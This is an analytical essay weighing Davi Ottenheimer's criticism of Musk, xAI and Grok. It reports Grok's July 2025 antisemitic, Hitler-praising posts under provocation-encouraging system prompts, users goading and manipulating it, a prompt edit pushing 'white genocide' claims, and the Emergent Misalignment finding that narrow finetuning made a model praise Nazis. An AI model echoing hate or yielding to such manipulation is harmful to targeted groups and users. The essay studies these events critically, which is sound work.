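# Davi Ottenheimer's criticism of Elon Musk, xAI and Grok

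## Who is Davi Ottenheimer, and what are xAI and Grok?

Davi Ottenheimer is an information-security practitioner who writes the blog flyingpenguin. In posts from 2025 and 2026, he criticizes Elon Musk, Musk's AI company xAI, and xAI's chatbot Grok, which also replies publicly to users on the social network X. He argues that Grok's hateful outputs result from choices people at xAI made, and that what Musk's companies say about AI safety is not credible. He concludes that governments and other AI companies should not trust systems Musk controls.

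The posts are hard to read neutrally. Ottenheimer calls Musk a Nazi and a fraud, sometimes in posts about something else. But he also makes claims about how a piece of software behaves and who could change it, and readers can check those claims without sharing his opinion of Musk.

### A career in security

flyingpenguin is both Ottenheimer's blog and his consultancy. According to its About page, he has spent over three decades in security engineering, operations and assessment, including forensics, which involves working out what happened in a breach. His employers have included Yahoo!, Barclays Global Investors, the data-storage company EMC and the database company MongoDB. In *Babar-ians at the Gate*, a talk he gave while at EMC, Ottenheimer (2015) dates the Yahoo! job to 2006 and the consultancy to 2009.

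IANS Research, a security advisory firm, lists Ottenheimer as MongoDB's first chief information security officer. In 2017 he set up a team there to build client-side field-level encryption, which MongoDB released in 2019. It lets an application encrypt sensitive entries, such as a medical record number, before sending them to the database, so the people running the database cannot read them. Engineers who build this kind of encryption assume that customers should not have to trust the operator, meaning whoever runs a system or the machines beneath it and can therefore inspect or change what it does. Much of Ottenheimer's writing about Musk concerns operators in this sense.

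He co-wrote *Securing the Virtual Environment*, which Wiley published in 2012. It is less clear whether his book on big data, *The Realities of Securing Big Data*, ever came out. One bookseller lists it as a hard-to-find Wiley paperback from 2020 and another dates it to 2019, but his own About page still calls it his next book. A related e-book exists, and Java Code Geeks' *The Rationale for Securing Big Data* prints an extract in which he says that security itself improves when it runs on big-data systems, so he does not oppose large-scale computing as such.

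Ottenheimer has degrees in political science and philosophy from Macalester College and in international history from the London School of Economics, where he wrote a thesis on disinformation and asymmetric warfare. This background probably explains why his posts about software faults so often turn to the history of the 1930s.

He also has a stake in the subject. In a conference talk, Ottenheimer (2021) gave his job as vice president of trust and digital ethics at Inrupt, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, co-founded. Inrupt develops Solid, a system that lets people keep their data in stores they control instead of on a platform's servers. Someone who works on Solid has professional reasons to dislike a network like X, whoever owns it.

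### How he judges an AI system

Ottenheimer's distrust of Musk began with Tesla's claims about its driver-assistance system. In flyingpenguin's *Tesla FSD Shows AI Getting Worse Over Time*, a post from about October 2025, he recalls a 2016 keynote "about Tesla's algorithms being murderous", which he gave after Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot. His abstract for the talk, *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote* (Ottenheimer, 2016), presents the death as avoidable. But according to Wagenseil (2016), a journalist who reported on the talk, Ottenheimer held Brown just as culpable as Tesla for letting the car take over, which the 2025 post doesn't mention.

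The keynote was about more than one carmaker. Wagenseil reported that Ottenheimer used the word "authoritomation" for handing authority to automated systems, and said of machines that "they repeat the same mistakes we do, only faster". Five years later, Ottenheimer asked how many times a product must fail a basic rule before we accept that it may never become safe. By this test, a product's record matters far more than the company's promises.

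By 2025 he had connected this to an older idea from his own field. Security professionals traditionally protect three properties of data: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), availability (it is there when needed) and integrity (nobody has improperly altered it). He and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote two essays arguing that integrity now matters most. In the earlier one, Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, they write that a future full of AI agents needs data and computation that people can verify. Berkman Klein Center's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) quotes their forecast that integrity controls will spread as the certificates behind secure websites did, from a luxury for banks to a baseline everywhere.

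The later essay, Berkman Klein Center's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), divides integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity, the least familiar of the four, concerns whether information flows in line with the expectations people had when they gave it. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) gives the example of a smart speaker that listens to family conversations and builds advertising profiles from them. The family would have a grievance even if the data were accurate.

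Applying this idea of integrity to a chatbot lets Ottenheimer treat slanted or hateful answers as a security failure, even when no hacker broke in and no data leaked. But integrity rules out only *improper* alteration, and a company is normally entitled to alter its own product. Anyone who calls Grok's behaviour an integrity failure therefore has to say whose expectations xAI broke. The most promising answer is probably the users', since xAI offered them a truth-seeking machine.

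His flyingpenguin post *Let AI Dangle*, from the summer of 2025, is the clearest statement of what he wants done about such failures. It discusses an outage at sketch.dev, which makes an AI coding tool. A language model was moving code from one file to another and changed the word "break" to "continue". In most programming languages, "break" leaves a loop and "continue" starts its next round, so the swap can keep a program running when it should have stopped. A person would have cut and pasted the text, but the model deleted the old passage and wrote it out again, which leaves room for copying errors. A human reviewer missed the one altered word among many moved lines, and the code went live.

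The sketch.dev team responded by giving the model a clipboard so it would copy text exactly. Ottenheimer thought this was the wrong lesson, and compared it to cutting every speed limit to 5 mph after a car accident. People had reviewed, merged and deployed the code, he wrote, and nobody had taken responsibility for it. He wants "accountable humans using powerful tools wisely", and proposed that a named person vouch for every AI-written change, with light review for formatting and much stricter checks for changes to a program's logic.

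That comparison misrepresents the clipboard. The model can still rewrite code when someone wants that, and the tool only stops it from retyping code it was supposed to move. The team had also explained that standard review software does not flag a changed line inside a moved block, so a conscientious, named reviewer could have missed it too. A company can have both the clipboard and the named reviewer.

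The post is relevant to Musk because of how it assigns blame. Ottenheimer says the model made "a reasonable interpretation" and blames only the people around it. Unlike researchers who mainly fear that a capable AI will pursue its own goals, he thinks the danger comes from people who deploy a system and then refuse to take responsibility for it.

### The posts as evidence

The blog's tagline is "a blog about the poetry of information security, since 1995". In an essay on flyingpenguin about AI and human judgement, Ottenheimer says this poetry is in "the lived practice of protecting systems and people from harm". The oldest dated entries in the archive are from December 2001. That month, in *Update*, Ottenheimer (2001) announced that software had replaced his hand-coded pages. Two days later Ottenheimer (2001) described the site as "always my personal space written by me", and it still reads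 that way, with no sign of an editor.

Most of Ottenheimer's relevant posts are short, and he usually writes them in response to a news story. He writes quickly and on a wide range of subjects. On 19 November 2026 he published one post on Musk's politics and another on an Israeli firm's presence in the app of the coffee chain Tim Hortons. Musk is far from his only target in AI. In April 2026 he published several hostile posts about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

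The October 2025 flyingpenguin post *OpenAI CISO Admits They Have Become the Theranos of AI* shows how Ottenheimer mixes verifiable facts with unsupported accusations. OpenAI had released a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and its security chief had publicly called prompt injection (hiding commands for the agent in a web page) an "unsolved security problem". Ottenheimer quotes this accurately and adds an independent developer's finding that one of the browser's protections did not work when he tried it. He then calls the security chief a "surveillance industry plant", based on a previous job at the data-analysis company Palantir, and says the announcement documents criminal intent. The quotations support the complaint that OpenAI shipped a product with a known weakness, but they don't come close to supporting the claims about a plant or criminal intent.

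Ottenheimer treated Musk the same way that month. Musk had told investors that he wanted "a strong influence" over the "robot army" he planned to build, and had said that robots could end poverty. Ottenheimer compared these remarks to Hitler's promises to German farmers and the unemployed. Musk's remarks are evidence of how much personal control he wants, but the comparison only expresses Ottenheimer's fear of what Musk would do with it.

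### xAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. The company said it would "understand the true nature of the universe", as Pastis (2023) reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* Musk had sat on OpenAI's first board, left in 2018, and spent years warning that AI threatened civilisation. xAI's website listed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

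xAI released Grok in November 2023. PolitiFact describes it as Musk's alternative to chatbots he regards as left-leaning, and says programmers under his direction have worked to remove "woke ideology" from its replies. xAI described its aim as "truth-seeking", and used the term again after Grok published antisemitic and Hitler-praising replies on X around 8 July 2025. Find Way's *Elon Musk's Grok AI calls itself 'MechaHitler,' goes on an antisemitic spree* (2025), a repost of a Mashable report, quotes a statement that xAI "is training only truth-seeking". The two aims are hard to reconcile, because engineers who want a model to follow the evidence cannot also decide in advance which political direction its answers should move in.

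In March 2025 xAI acquired X, which put the chatbot, the network where it posts and part of the text it trains on under one company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

By then the founding team was breaking up. Musk had started xAI with eleven co-founders, and nine had left by mid-March 2026, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk told staff that some people suit the early stages of a venture better than the later ones. But on 12 March he wrote publicly that xAI "was not built right first time around" and promised to rebuild it from the foundations, in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as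 Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two co-founders had left by 28 March, The Next Web reported. In May, Wayt's organisation chart *SpaceX and xAI* (2026) showed the SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls in charge.

These departures leave Musk as the only founder who has been at xAI throughout, which supports Ottenheimer's habit of treating the company's conduct as Musk's. But different people now build Grok, so an engineering blunder from 2025 is weaker evidence of how the company works today.

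SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026, and its AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, released a new flagship model that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October Musk agreed, in a reply to a user on X, to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. He gave no date, according to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters story. The AI unit began as a start-up with a safety adviser on its website and is now a division of a publicly traded rocket company, which also has an agreement with Anthropic. The unit has one of the world's largest AI supercomputers and a ready audience for Grok on X.

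### What sets a chatbot's behaviour

Much of the dispute over Grok is about which part of it went wrong, so it helps to know how a company makes a chatbot. A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to compute which fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. The company first trains the model on a huge amount of writing, adjusting the numbers when its predictions are wrong. The choice of writing matters because a model trained on many posts from X can continue a conversation in the style of those posts, including the abusive ones.

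A model at this stage will continue any text and makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further. People or other models write good answers or rate the model's attempts, and the company adjusts the numbers again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Somebody has to decide which answers count as good, including whether a provocative answer about religion or race should score well or badly.

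The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that an operator gives the chatbot before it reads any user's message. An employee can change the chatbot's replies for everyone by editing a text file, without retraining the model, and can undo the change by restoring the old file.

Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, recorded several such edits that xAI made in July 2025. In one, xAI told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When users asked Grok for its surname, it had been searching online and answering "Hitler", so xAI also told it not to trust the web or X about its own identity.

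As the surname problem shows, a chatbot's answer also depends on what else it reads just before replying, such as search results or earlier posts in a thread. In its explanation of the July 2025 posts, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which it said led Grok to echo the hostility in what it had just read.

The layers interact, so the fault may not lie in just one of them. An instruction to be blunt may produce dry humour from one model and slurs from another, depending on how each company trained its model. PolitiFact thought that Grok's training, xAI's instructions and the material Grok draws on had all probably contributed. Someone with access to the model could partly separate these influences by keeping the model fixed, changing the instructions and comparing the answers, but only xAI can examine its training data and ratings.

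By the standard of "Let AI Dangle", it hardly affects who is responsible whether such answers came from Grok's training or its system prompt, because people at xAI chose the data, the ratings and the instructions. It matters much more for intent. One person can add a careless line to a system prompt in an afternoon, but training a model takes many people and a lot of money, so xAI would find it much harder to call the answers an accident if it had trained Grok towards them.

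## Were Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 an accident?

In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it after it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Grok's statement was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists replies claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines caused millions of deaths. Other users sent in Holocaust denial, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

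On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that holiday weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another, which NPR quotes, was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could back them up.

Problems appeared almost at once, and *No, Grok, No*, thezvi's blog commentary of 9 July, collects early examples. A user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, and Grok said yes, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Another asked whether a particular group was putting "subversive" themes into Hollywood films, and Grok named Jewish executives.

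The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok attacked the account and added "that surname? Every damn time", a phrase antisemites use about Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in a later reply it recommended camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. In a letter to Musk released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour.

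xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and stopped Grok's text replies that same Tuesday. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". It was, he went on, "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially", and he said xAI was dealing with it. He was answering comments that a user had been trying to get controversial statements out of Grok, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, an Associated Press story. xAI's apology followed in the night of 11 to 12 July.

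### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed an update to its own code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the technical part at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code "upstream" of the bot. The change accidentally brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer meant to use, which affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. They were live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

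xAI reported running "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which instructions had caused the hateful replies. An ablation removes part of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. Here that would mean showing Grok the same threads with some instructions deleted and checking whether the hateful replies stopped. xAI did not say whether it removed lines one at a time or in groups, and it published no figures.

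xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already said. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging answer ahead of its "core values", so it matched hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused.

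In other words, the bot was following its instructions in threads full of extremists. This is plausible, and one observation supports it. People could still talk to Grok in a private tab, and thezvi reports that the private version had not behaved the same way. If both versions ran on the same model, the difference must have come from outside the model.

xAI's explanation is incomplete. The Hollywood replies came before the update that xAI blamed. Gizmodo had also noticed antisemitic output from Grok the previous weekend, and thought Tuesday's was much worse. So the old instructions may explain why the output got worse, but they can't explain why it began. xAI also didn't list the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt among the causes, although it had removed that line on the day of the posts.

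xAI also claimed more than its experiments could support. It wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a sentence quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). Deleting instructions while keeping the model fixed can show that an instruction mattered. It can't show that the model didn't, since models differ in how they take the same instruction.

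Outsiders suspected the model rather than the prompt from the start. Before xAI published its account, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training would "more likely explain this than a system prompt". If a few lines of prompt were all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. thezvi was very confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had this effect. Neither had seen the three lines that xAI later blamed, so they were judging a weaker version of the prompt explanation.

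### Ottenheimer's reading

Ottenheimer wrote that "Mechahitler was no accident" in *“Mechahitler” xAI Co-Founder Quits Swastika Brand to Start VC*, a flyingpenguin post about Igor Babuschkin's departure. He gives no technical argument for this claim. He contrasts talk of human flourishing with what Grok published, refers to "willfully harmful outcomes", and quotes the law professor Nicolas Suzor, who said xAI had changed Grok to bring its answers closer to "Musk's ideological view".

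In flyingpenguin's *Pentagon Signs Huge Contract With Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler”*, Ottenheimer calls Musk's remark an apology designed "to spread the idea that Nazism is what people want". He points out that Musk could have condemned Nazism or fired someone, and accuses him of offering "Nazism as a service" instead.

Ottenheimer is right that Musk's remark expresses no disgust, and the remark also blames users first. But Ottenheimer quotes "Too eager to please" and then uses an ellipsis to cut the words about Grok being manipulated and xAI addressing the problem. The full remark describes a defect that bad actors exploited, which is self-serving but nearly the opposite of saying that the public wants Nazism.

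The post also never mentions xAI's apology, which was public by then and called the behaviour horrific. Ottenheimer could fairly answer that the company's apology isn't Musk's, but the omission seems hard to justify when he complains that Musk did not distance himself from the output.

"No accident" could mean that xAI's choices caused the posts, that its leaders should have foreseen them, or that its leaders wanted them. Ottenheimer shifts between these meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

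### Did xAI's choices cause the posts?

Yes, xAI's account establishes it. Its employees wrote the three lines, left them where an update could reactivate them, and released the update. If Messing is right that the training was at fault, xAI also chose the training.

The best reply is Musk's claim that users caused the posts, which has some merit. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and the question about a 20th-century figure was plainly meant to elicit Hitler's name. thezvi adds that users had unlimited attempts, shared only the worst results, and could hide invisible instructions in their messages, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok was responding to. Messing also thought Musk had a point, since it is hard to train a model to resist every trick.

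But Messing didn't think manipulation explained all of the posts, and Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the manipulation story "easily falsified" in a TechCrunch report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. X also had plenty of trolls in June. Trolls can explain why a particular thread went bad, but not why Grok got so much worse in one week of July, when the change we know of was to xAI's software.

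Musk seems to have changed his position. PC Gamer reported that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. A regression is a fault that an update introduces, so by his account users exploited a weakness that xAI had left in Grok.

### Should its leaders have expected them?

A company could cause something like this without being careless. xAI had more warning than most.

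The oldest warning was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, users had baited it into praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it down and apologized. Tay was a fairly exact precedent for Grok, which nine years later was running on the same network with instructions to match the tone of the people talking to it.

xAI also had its own. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white people there are victims of an organized campaign of killing. One user asked about a pitcher's pay and got a paragraph about farm murders. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted the claim himself. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish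 its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

That same month Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder (2025) suggested that this could be a side effect of the South Africa change, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its prompt, which is weak evidence because chatbots often describe their prompts incorrectly. If the description is right, then by July, when xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, the company had already seen what can happen when Grok is instructed to doubt respectable sources.

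Grok's Hollywood replies were public at least a day before the 7 July update. By xAI's timeline, staff noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July, yet the bot stayed up until about 3 p.m. Pacific time. That evening the company announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Messing had described such a check as one of the basic things he would want in place, so it's fair to ask why xAI hadn't introduced one earlier.

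xAI's defenders can say that nobody predicted anything this extreme. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, saying that in 2005 he would have thought such a forecast too gloomy. But xAI didn't need to foresee the name MechaHitler. It needed to foresee that a bot trained partly on X, told to be provocative and to mirror its company, would say hateful things, and to test for that before release. The members of Congress asked Musk what tests xAI had run. I have seen no better question about the episode than that one, and the apology doesn't answer it.

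### Did they want them?

The evidence here is much thinner. Musk said publicly that he wanted a chatbot whose answers were closer to his own views, and xAI changed the prompt accordingly. The Forward also noted that the July posts resembled Musk's own complaints about Jews, including a claim that they promote "dialectical hatred" of white people. Someone who already believes that Musk sympathizes with Nazis will find this persuasive, but wanting a chatbot to give fewer left-wing answers is very different from wanting it to praise Hitler, and no public evidence shows that anyone at xAI asked for the latter.

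The May episode is better evidence of deliberate steering than the July one because somebody chose a political topic and wrote it into the prompt. The change went in at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which led many people to suspect Musk, but no evidence has come out that he made it. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company blamed a "rogue employee". The change didn't work very well as propaganda, since the reply to the baseball question went on to say that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined".

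Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, raised a similar suspicion that it was built to agree with its owner. TechCrunch and others read summaries of the model's reasoning and found that it seemed to look up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, offered another explanation, quoted in Siebel School's *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025). Ringer said that a model has no opinions of its own, so it treats "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports. If that is right, xAI need not have programmed the behaviour deliberately, and its later instruction to use "independent analysis" was a fix. The bot that praised Hitler on 8 July was the older Grok 3, so Grok 4's searches do little to explain why it did so.

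Grok has also been a poor mouthpiece for Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* found that it often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. Grok had even described his gesture at an event for Trump's inauguration, which many observers likened to a Nazi salute, as "Fascism". The July posts also caused trouble for xAI in the week it was launching a new model. A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission.

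*Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes one way a model could come to praise Hitler without its developer intending it. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security hole and didn't warn the user. The examples had nothing to do with politics or Jews. On eight selected open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, the retrained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the ordinary GPT-4o gave none. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis with admiration. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, which suggests that the model was picking up on the apparent ill intent rather than the bad code itself.

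thezvi thought something like this probably played some part at xAI. That is a guess, since xAI has not published its training data. But the experiment does show that engineers can push a model in one direction and get Nazi sympathies they never asked for, which weakens any argument from "it praised Hitler" to "they wanted it to". It is much less help to xAI on the question of care. The ordinary GPT-4o did not behave this way, so the result gives no support to the idea that any company's chatbot would have done the same. And the paper was out more than four months before July.

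xAI most likely pushed Grok to the right in a hurry, with instructions that encouraged provocation, and went much further than it intended. Calling the result "no accident" is reasonable if that means negligence. Ottenheimer's claim of wilful harm requires evidence of intent, and he has none.

### The swastika claim

Ottenheimer's case about intent relies on a belief he had formed two years earlier, that Musk had rebranded Twitter with a Nazi symbol. He sets it out in *Twitter's "X" Design Based on Nazi Swastika*, a 2023 flyingpenguin post that he has since updated several times. He argues that antisemites' use of the swastika began in the late 1800s with an "X" design on an object that a German archaeologist dug up in 1871. He adds that a slogan for the rebranded app resembled a Nazi-era phrase about a glorious death, and that Musk's plan for an "everything app" recalls *Gleichschaltung*,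 the Nazis' programme to bring all of German society under their control. He also lists appearances of the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", in Tesla's marketing.

The logo has a simpler, ordinary explanation. It is a double-struck capital X, a character from mathematical typesetting, as Boing Boing (2023) reported, and Musk had asked the public for designs only that weekend. He had been using the letter in names for years, including SpaceX and the Tesla Model X, as Shin (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk’s long obsession with the letter X*. The logo also lacks the bent arms that make a swastika recognizable, and without that requirement many innocent things would count as swastikas.

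Ottenheimer used to apply a stricter test. In flyingpenguin's *What Pinwheel Isn't a Swastika?*, written before Twitter became X, he defended the logo of the clothing company Columbia, which some people thought looked like a swastika. He noted that the founders had fled Nazi Germany, and he saw nothing to show that their daughter meant to spread Nazism by adopting the logo. He also cleared Sun Microsystems and Google, attributing such resemblances to "accidental framing". By that standard, the X logo needs evidence of intent too. Ottenheimer might say that Musk's politics supply it, but then the logo adds nothing to the case against him.

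Ottenheimer also treats Musk's silence as a kind of confession, writing in a January 2025 update that Musk "has refused to deny his Hitler salute" and had attacked his critics instead. Musk had mocked the accusation as "dirty tricks", but in February he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he was not a Nazi. He had already denied on X in November 2023 that he was antisemitic, after endorsing a post that accused Jewish communities of stirring up hatred of white people. Later that month he apologized for the endorsement and called it perhaps the dumbest thing he had ever posted.

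A denial doesn't settle what someone believes, and Musk's critics can point to his conduct on X. But others who looked at the same evidence did not all reach Ottenheimer's conclusion. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had defended Musk earlier in 2025, when many other Jewish organizations would not. In July it still called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", without relying on a theory about the logo.

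## Does Musk's record discredit what he says about AI safety?

Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Musk, left the company on 13 August 2025, five weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts. He was starting a venture capital firm to support AI safety and invest in companies that "advance humanity". According to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025), he decided to leave after a dinner with Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. They had discussed how to build AI safely so that the children who use it would flourish.

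Ottenheimer's post about the departure is largely an attack on that word, "flourish". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People at xAI talk about benefiting humanity and helping future generations flourish.
2. Meanwhile, xAI's chatbot produced antisemitic abuse and called itself MechaHitler.
3. When a company's words and its products conflict, we should judge it by its products.
4. So nobody should trust such talk from xAI, which serves to deflect blame for the harm.

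Ottenheimer also draws a comparison with the Nazis, who promised future prosperity, and with eugenicists, who justified their programmes as social progress. But he concedes that the "concerning pattern isn't the language itself", which undermines most of the comparison. Nearly every political party, charity and school promises children a better future, so we can learn almost nothing about people from the fact that they make this promise. The third step is the important one, and it's a sensible rule even without the historical comparisons. Ottenheimer had been applying it to Tesla since 2016.

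The trouble is that the words he attacks are Babuschkin's, and Babuschkin was on his way out. Ottenheimer presents them as xAI's "leadership" speaking.

Babuschkin, an xAI founder, left the company to work on AI safety. He may have decided that xAI was the wrong place for that work, which would support Ottenheimer's criticism, but he didn't say so. He praised the company and recalled that Musk had warned about powerful AI for years, and Musk thanked him publicly. Departing founders have many reasons to be polite, so his praise is weak evidence too.

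Ottenheimer's own rule of judging people by what they do also supports a kinder view of Babuschkin than Ottenheimer takes. Babuschkin left xAI and started a fund for safety, which Ottenheimer calls failing upward. Some suspicion is reasonable because Babuschkin helped build Grok, but a fair judgement would have to wait until he had funded something.

### Musk's own warnings

An argument about Musk should draw on his own words. Ottenheimer doesn't seem to have written a flyingpenguin post about the open letter Musk signed in 2023 or Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which are probably Musk's two best-known acts as an advocate of AI safety. The comparison that follows therefore applies Ottenheimer's rule to evidence he hasn't discussed.

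Musk was warning about AI long before he owned an AI company. In October 2014 he said it could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and likened building it to summoning a demon (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). Ten years later, while xAI was raising money, he still called it "a significant existential threat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

The 2023 letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Perrigo (2023) reported that March, in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, that Musk had signed it. He founded xAI the same month. A pause would have held back OpenAI but not xAI, which had no model yet. Musk later said he had never expected the labs to agree.

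At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked why Musk hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of The Verge's trial coverage. That is true, but it's an odd answer because he wanted people to act on the letter.

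At the same trial, he said that AI "could kill us all", according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury decided that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and never settled whose account of his motives was right.

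When Musk launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the MechaHitler posts, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He also said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes this in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* and sees a kind of "reckless indifference" in Musk.

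On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). In February he had called Anthropic "misanthropic" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). He changed his mind in May, when Anthropic leased one of his data centres. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) points out that his praise began just as Anthropic was turning from a competitor into a customer.

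Musk has repeated these warnings for twelve years, which suggests he is sincere. But the warnings didn't oblige him to do anything, so xAI's actions on safety are better evidence of how seriously he takes the risk.

### xAI's safety record

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and other AI companies promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, and had done the same with earlier versions.

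xAI was also late with its risk framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and the results that would stop a release. Its February 2025 draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an update within three months (xAI, 2025). The final version is dated 20 August, more than six months after the draft (xAI, 2025). At about the same time, xAI published its first model card, a report of the tests run on a particular model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophes.

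xAI has revised the framework since. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 covers four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model

xAI now makes safety evaluations a precondition of public release. It also assigns "risk owners" to watch for particular problems, which is close to the accountable humans Ottenheimer asked for in "Let AI Dangle".

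The weak point is how xAI decides whether to release a model. It promises to go ahead only if the risks are "acceptable", but its sections on assessing risk and approving a release set no numerical limit for test results, so an outsider can't check whether a model passed. In August 2025 xAI had at least aimed to give quantitative thresholds.

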